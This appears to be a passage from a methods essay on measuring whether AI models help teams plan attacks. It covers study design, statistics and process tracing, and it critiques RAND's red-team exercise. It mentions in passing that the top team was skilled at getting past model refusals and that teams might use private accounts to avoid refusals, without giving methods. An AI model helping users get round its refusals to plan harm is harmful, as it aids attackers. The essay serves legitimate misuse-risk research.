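A correlation of 0.5 would be strong for this kind of research, but if a study of eight teams found one, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.32 to +0.89. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of that size would find a significant correlation only about a quarter of the time. Every significant positive result would also overstate the true correlation, because with eight teams a correlation must be at least 0.71 to be significant.

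Logging thousands of prompts doesn't change this. Suppose each of the eight teams sends 500 prompts, and an analyst builds a table with 4,000 rows, each giving one prompt's length and the score of the team that sent it. Standard software would treat the rows as 4,000 separate results and might report a tiny p-value, but the table contains only eight scores, each repeated 500 times. Better logs are useful because they measure use more accurately, but they don't increase the number of plans.

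Rating planning steps separately adds some information, though less than the number of ratings suggests. Statisticians measure the similarity of results within a group by the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if ratings from the same team are no more alike than ratings from different teams and 1 if they are identical. Suppose experts rate 20 steps from each of eight teams and the intraclass correlation is 0.3. For estimating an average across teams, the 160 ratings are worth

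160 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 24

independent ones. However finely researchers divide the plans, the figure can't rise above 8 / 0.3, or about 27.

For some questions, the natural unit of analysis is smaller than a team. Researchers who want to know how often a model refused requests can count requests, as long as they account for the possibility that one persistent team may have sent half of them. Such counts can describe the AI system's behaviour in some detail, but they don't show how it affected the plans.

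### Designs that randomise more than access

Researchers can get better evidence about use and mechanisms if they randomise part of what the teams would otherwise choose. The mildest way to do this is an encouragement design. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes a form in which researchers randomly assign the treatment, here access or no access to AI, and then randomly encourage the mediator, discourage it or do neither. In a planning exercise, the mediator could be time spent checking sources, which teams with or without AI access can do.

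To estimate the effect of AI use itself, researchers would encourage use only among teams with access. Suppose reminders to consult the AI system raise the share of teams that use it from 40% to 70%, and the average score rises by 0.15 points. The effect of use is then 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 points for teams that used AI because of the reminder. Reminders should not include planning hints, which could improve the score without any AI. For example, "remember that the AI system is available" only encourages use, but "ask the AI system whether your schedule is realistic" also prompts the team to check its schedule.

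Encouragement requires a large sample because it changes AI use in only some teams. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, researchers who could dictate use would need about 90 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 points. Researchers who could only send reminders would have to detect an effect of 0.15 points, which takes about 1,000 teams in each group. Encouragement is therefore much more practical for short individual tasks than for weeks of teamwork.

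Researchers can estimate AI's effect more precisely from a small number of teams by randomising access separately for each planning step. Suppose 12 teams each work on eight steps and have AI for a random four, arranged so that half of the teams have AI for any given step. Experts rate each step, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points after adjusting for differences between teams and between steps. If AI helps every team about equally, the margin of error is about 0.5 points, compared with about 1.5 if six teams had AI for their whole plan and six did not. Most of the gain comes from comparing each team's work with and without AI, so a strong team no longer favours one condition.

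The weakness is carryover. Teams keep what they learned from AI after they lose access, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Imai's *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* lists the absence of carryover among the assumptions of a two-stage crossover design, calls it untestable there, and suggests a longer gap between stages. A gap does little when the carryover is knowledge. With eight steps in random order, though, researchers can check whether teams do better on a step without AI if they had AI on the step before. They can also give every team the same prepared draft at the start of each step, so that earlier mistakes and successes don't accumulate. But teams then no longer develop a single continuous plan, so researchers can't measure any benefit from saving time on one step and spending it on another.

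Researchers could also give all AI teams the same model but randomly vary whether it refuses certain requests, how quickly it answers or how confidently it words its answers. Because teams don't choose their condition, comparing those whose model refuses more with those whose model refuses less gives the overall effect of refusals. That effect may include lost information, wasted time and lower trust in later answers, which this comparison can't separate. Since a less restricted model may produce dangerous material, researchers could first add artificial refusals to a harmless planning task and see how people respond.

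Researchers can also test a suspected mechanism by removing it. Acharya and colleagues discuss experiments that fix the mediator for some participants and let it vary for others. If AI helps mainly by finding background facts, researchers could give half of the teams in each arm a file containing those facts. Suppose AI access adds 0.6 points without the file and 0.2 points with it. The file has removed two-thirds of the benefit, which is good evidence that background facts matter, though it might also have changed how teams used AI for everything else. Detecting a difference between two access effects takes about four times as many teams as detecting a single access effect of the same size, so the design is realistic only for short exercises or separately rated steps.

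## Tracing whether AI shaped one team's plan

Experiments that randomise more than access need more teams than most planning exercises have. With only a few teams, researchers can use process tracing, which means studying one team closely and asking which explanation of its plan best fits the records. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes the method as a systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, which here means records we would expect under one explanation but not under another.

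### The claim, its rivals and their traces

Suppose a team planning a trade fair decides to use two small halls instead of one large one, and the rest of its plan follows from that choice. The claim is that the AI system was the source of the two-hall idea, and its rivals are that the idea came from a team member or a website. Each explanation predicts different traces:

| Source of the idea | Trace to look for |
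|---|---|
| AI system | The idea is in the system's output before anyone on the team mentions it. |
| Team member | The idea is in a member's notes or messages from before the team asked the AI system about halls. |
| Website | The team opened a page containing the idea shortly before adding it to the draft. |

Collier suggests starting with a timeline of events, then working out which evidence would confirm or contradict each causal idea in it.

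### Four tests

Traces differ in how much they prove. Collier adapts four tests from the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether failing rules out a claim and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

| Test | If the trace is there | If it is not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight doubt | The team sent unusually many prompts on the day it chose two halls. |
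| Hoop | The claim survives, but is not confirmed | The claim is eliminated | The idea is in the AI log before it is in any draft. |
| Smoking gun | The claim is confirmed | Some doubt | The first draft with two halls repeats an odd mistake from the AI's answer, such as the name of a hall that doesn't exist. |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals are eliminated | The claim is eliminated | A complete recording of the team's work shows whether the first person to propose two halls was reading from the AI's answer. |

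BetterEvaluation, an online resource for people who evaluate programmes, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Collier instead combines weaker tests, which he illustrates with a Sherlock Holmes story about a dead racehorse trainer. Hoop tests rule out two suspects, a man called Simpson and the trainer himself. Several weaker clues then suggest that the horse killed him. This reasoning works only if the list of suspects is complete. In a planning exercise, researchers may forget to list a facilitator's hint or a conversation with a friend as a possible influence on the plan.

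The same record can also be a strong or weak test, depending on what researchers assume. An unusual surgical knife found with the trainer is a smoking gun if nobody would carry one innocently, but only a straw in the wind if it might be a coincidence.

### Putting numbers on a trace

Researchers can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much a trace should change their confidence in a claim. They need three numbers: the probability of the claim before they look (the prior), the probability of finding the trace if the claim is true, and the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

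Suppose the prior for the AI system as the source is 0.4. If the claim is true, there is a 0.95 chance that the idea appears in the log before any draft. The figure is not 1 because an analyst might fail to recognise the idea in different words. If the claim is false, the chance is still 0.5, because teams often discuss their own ideas with an AI system before writing them down. If the researchers find the trace, the probability of the claim becomes

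(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.38 / 0.68 ≈ 0.56

If they look and don't find it, the probability becomes

(0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06

This is a typical hoop test. Passing it raises the claim's probability only from 0.4 to 0.56, while failing it nearly rules the claim out.

Gaps in the log greatly weaken the second inference. Suppose the log has lost some exchanges at random, so that there is only a certain chance that it kept the relevant one:

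| Chance that the log kept the exchange | Claim if the trace is found | Claim if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Random gaps make the trace harder to find whether or not the claim is true, so finding it is as strong evidence for the claim as it would be with complete records. But with half of the exchanges missing, an unsuccessful search lowers the claim's probability only from 0.4 to 0.32. The gaps may not be random. If members used private accounts for questions that the study's system refused, the missing exchanges could be the ones that mattered most, and an unsuccessful search would be even weaker evidence against the claim.

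Researchers can add more traces one at a time, but they have to allow for any connection between them. Suppose two members say in their debriefs that the idea came from the AI system, and each statement on its own is twice as likely if that is true as if it is false. Together, the statements raise the probability from 0.56 to about 0.84 if they are independent, but only to about 0.72 if the second member is repeating what the first told her, because her statement then adds nothing.

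### Comparing rivals by name

The 0.5 in this calculation combines everything that could have happened if the AI system was not the source. Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* that researchers should compare a claim with specific rivals instead of with "the claim is false". In their example, a suspect's glove at a crime scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only alternative is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

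For the two-hall idea, suppose a member's own idea would appear in the log before any draft 70% of the time, because this team likes to try out its ideas on the AI system. An idea from a website would do so only 20% of the time, because members usually copy such ideas straight into the draft. With suitable priors, these figures average out to the same 0.5:

| Source of the idea | Prior | Chance of the trace | After finding the trace |
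|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Team member | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Website | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The trace has nearly ruled out the website as the source of the idea but provides almost no evidence about the team member. The researchers now need a record that helps distinguish the member from the AI system, such as one showing whether the idea first appeared in a prompt or in the system's output. Suppose it appeared in the output first. The chance of this is 0.95 if the system was the source and 0.2 if the member or the website was. The probability that the system was the source then rises to about 0.86.

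These calculations assume that exactly one explanation is true, but half of the idea may have come from a member and half from the AI system. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article points out that rival explanations can be compatible. Fairfield and Charman handle this by listing the mixtures as separate explanations, such as "mostly the member" and "both about equally". This fits the assumption, but researchers then have to define "mostly" and say which traces would distinguish it from "about equally".

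Fairfield and Charman also consider the four named tests unnecessary, because evidence always bears on a claim by degree rather than as a pass or fail. The names are still useful for planning a search, as long as researchers don't treat a failed hoop test as proof that a claim is false.

A more serious objection is that the numbers are partly guesswork. In the simple calculation, changing the 0.5 to 0.3 gives 0.68 instead of 0.56, and changing it to 0.8 gives 0.44. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They suggest trying several priors, or reporting only how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another, so that readers can use their own priors. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defend the method against doubts about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Bennett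 (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, adds that it clarifies the logic even for researchers who prefer not to use numbers.

The numbers are most useful for finding where two analysts disagree. If one puts the chance of seeing the trace under the rival explanations at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, they can look for evidence on that point. For example, they could take planning steps where dated notes prove that a team member had the idea first, and count how often the idea then appeared in the AI log before it appeared in a draft.

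### RAND's highest-scoring team

In RAND's exercise, the team skilled at getting past refusals wrote the best-rated plan. Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to the team's reading of the academic literature. Their conclusion combines two claims, that the model was not responsible for the score and that the reading was.

The first explanation has better support. If the model had supplied the plan's central tactics, they should appear in the chat log, but Mouton and colleagues found that the team had not relied on the model for them. The explanation that the model supplied the tactics therefore fails a hoop test. The test is fairly strong because teams could use their assigned model only through an interface that RAND recorded. But Mouton and colleagues didn't publish the exchanges behind their conclusion, so readers can't judge how thoroughly they searched.

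The model might still have helped the team understand the papers, for instance by explaining a difficult passage. An analyst who looked only for the source of the content would credit the papers and miss this help. To test for it, researchers would need to know whether the team opened its main papers before or after discussing them with the model.

The claim that reading produced the high score is weaker, because other teams read the literature too. One member of a main team said that a paper could provide 90% of what the team needed. To explain why one team did better, researchers would have to show that it read more than the others or understood more of what it read, which requires the same records from the other teams. The team's members may also have been unusually persistent or able, which could have led them both to read more and to plan better in ways unrelated to the reading.

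The two ratings behind the score raise another doubt. The team received 5.50 for biological feasibility and 5.00 for operational feasibility, compared with 4.25 and 3.00 for the internet-only team in the same scenario. We can raise one of the internet-only team's ratings at a time to see which contributed more to the gap in viability scores:

| Ratings used | Viability | Lead over internet-only team |
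|---|---|---|
| Biology 5.50, operations 3.00 | 4.06 | 0.49 |
| Biology 4.25, operations 5.00 | 4.61 | 1.04 |
| Biology 5.50, operations 5.00 | 5.24 | 1.67 |

Operations contributed about twice as much to the lead as biology did. It is also the part of the score that most needs explaining, because the team lacked operational experience yet received the highest operational rating of all fifteen teams. But Mouton and colleagues' specific evidence about academic papers concerns biology. They explain the operational rating much more vaguely, crediting the team's research sources and general approach.

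Lenient judging is another possible explanation. The shortened judging procedure could easily account for the team's first place, but probably not for its whole lead over the internet-only team. Having the full panel judge the plan under the normal procedure would have tested this directly.

### When the AI supplied an idea that the team didn't need from it

Even conclusive evidence that an idea came from the AI system doesn't show that the team would have missed it without the system. Suppose researchers estimate a 0.86 probability that the system supplied the two-hall idea and a 0.3 probability that the team would otherwise have missed it. The records used to trace the idea's source affect only the first estimate. The probability that the system both supplied the idea and was needed for it is 0.86 × 0.3 ≈ 0.26.

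An AI system can also be necessary to a plan without supplying the idea for it. If the system saved a team three days on other work, and a member used those days to think of the two-hall plan, the idea was hers, but she might not have had it without AI. The dependence codes would not capture this, because they record where the content of each decision came from.

Misuse risk also depends on what the team would have done without the AI system's idea. If it would have found another solution that was just as good, it would have been no worse off without the idea. If it would have found the same idea in week six instead of week two, the AI system saved it four weeks, which might or might not have improved the plan.

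### The test of whether information was online

Mouton and colleagues addressed this question by comparing the models' troubling answers in the logs with public sources. They defined a meaningful advantage as useful information that was "not otherwise readily accessible", and concluded that the answers generally mirrored what was already online.

This test is quick and doesn't require another team. If a thorough search finds nothing, the AI system probably supplied something that an internet-only team would have struggled to get. A successful search is much less informative, because a team without AI would still have had to find the information, understand it, trust it and do all of this in time to use it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming that the previous steps succeeded. The team would then use the information only about 24% of the time (0.6 ×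 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8).

Researchers who check availability also have an advantage over the team, because they have seen the answer and know what to search for. Mouton and colleagues cite a page of Google Scholar search results as evidence that one set of instructions was available. Such a page shows that relevant papers exist, but not that a novice would pick the right one or could follow it. They also note that the model had distilled the task into simple steps, which may be a benefit even if every step is published.

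A fairer test would give people of similar skill the question the team had at the time, without the AI system's answer, and let them search for as long as the team could have. This would measure whether they found, understood and trusted the information, but not whether they would have thought to ask the question.

### What control teams had instead

Matched control teams provide a better comparison because they have to come up with the questions as well as the answers. They should have the same task, hours and mix of skills as the AI team, so that the main difference is access to AI. Researchers can then check whether the control teams reached the same idea and when, or what they used instead if they didn't.

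One control team isn't enough to show whether an AI team's idea depended on AI. If the control team had the same idea, the AI team could probably have found it without AI, but a control team that missed it may just have been unlucky or have taken a different approach that made the idea irrelevant. Even if none of five control teams had the idea, the true share of such teams that would find it could be as high as 45%, using a one-sided 95% limit. If none of ten had it, the limit is 26%. RAND's highest-scoring team had no matched control team.

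Researchers could also pool control teams from several exercises that use the same task. This would be much cheaper than running new control teams each time. But people's search tools and experience with AI change, so older control teams would gradually become a poorer match.

### Can one case establish a cause?

Mahoney, a political scientist, writes that process tracing can help establish that two events happened and that the first caused the second. He says researchers infer this by combining observations from the case with generalisations they already have. Collier also considers process tracing important for evaluating causal claims, but warns that missing variables and measurement errors can affect it as much as they affect statistical work.

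Sceptics argue that process tracing can only rank explanations by how well they fit the records of what happened. In their view, it can't show that AI made a difference, because that claim is partly about how the same team would have done without AI, which nobody can observe.

Mahoney's account suggests that this objection is partly right. To conclude that a team would not have found an idea alone, an analyst has to rely on a generalisation, such as "teams like this rarely find it". If control teams support that generalisation, it and the log together make a reasonable case that the AI system shaped the plan. If the analyst merely assumes it, the causal conclusion is no better than the assumption. The AI team's records therefore can't settle the matter alone, but they are still needed because only they can show that the idea came from the AI system.

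Fairfield and Charman explicitly treat their version of the method as a ranking, because every probability depends on the list of explanations. They advise researchers who discover a new explanation to restart the analysis. Suppose someone realises that a facilitator may have hinted at using two halls and gives this explanation a prior of 0.2, shrinking the other priors in proportion. If a hint would have left the first trace half of the time, finding that trace now puts the AI system's probability at 0.47 instead of 0.56, even though the evidence is the same.

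Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), whose approach Fairfield and Charman discuss, address what would have happened otherwise more directly. They sort cases by how each would turn out with and without the treatment. Applied to whether a team produces a workable plan, their four types are:

| Type | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Succeeds | Fails |
| Adverse | Fails | Succeeds |
| Destined | Succeeds | Succeeds |
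| Chronic | Fails | Fails |

A team that has AI and succeeds must be either beneficial or destined. Process evidence can help distinguish the two if, for example, destined teams are more likely to have had a sound plan before they first consulted the AI system. Fairfield and Charman find the types cumbersome because nobody can observe them and they don't describe how an outcome came about. That criticism is fair if the aim is to explain one plan, but the types are worth using in misuse research because the difference between beneficial and destined teams is what matters there.

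### Effect size and other teams

The average effect of AI depends on how common each type of team is, so it can't be estimated from one team. If 20% of teams are beneficial and 10% are adverse, for example, AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. A researcher who correctly identifies one beneficial team learns that such teams exist, but not whether they make up 2% or 50% of teams, or whether adverse teams are more common.

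Even within one team, tracing an idea to the AI system doesn't show how many points the idea added to the plan's score. Researchers could estimate this by replacing the idea with whatever the team had in its previous draft, or with what control teams used, and asking new judges to rate both versions. The estimate would be rough, because replacing a central idea can leave the rest of the plan inconsistent and make the edited version look worse than anything the team would have submitted.

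One well-documented team that needed AI to make a workable plan would disprove the claim that AI never helps attackers plan, but one team that did well without much help from AI can't show that AI is generally unhelpful. Mouton and colleagues go too far when they suggest, from their highest-scoring team, that academic literature appears to be a more reliable resource than the models. They chose that team for close study after it had scored well, and they did not report an equally close study of teams that read just as much and did badly.

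Tracing several teams is more informative than tracing one, but it still gives only a rough estimate of how often AI supplies a plan's central idea. If AI supplied it in three plans out of five, the 95% confidence interval for teams in general would run from about 15% to 95%. Researchers can learn more by looking for what the three teams had in common. If none of the three had a member with relevant experience and both of the others did, experience may determine whether a team depends on AI for its central idea. Researchers could then test this on new teams with and without such a member, choosing the teams before anyone knows how their plans turn out.
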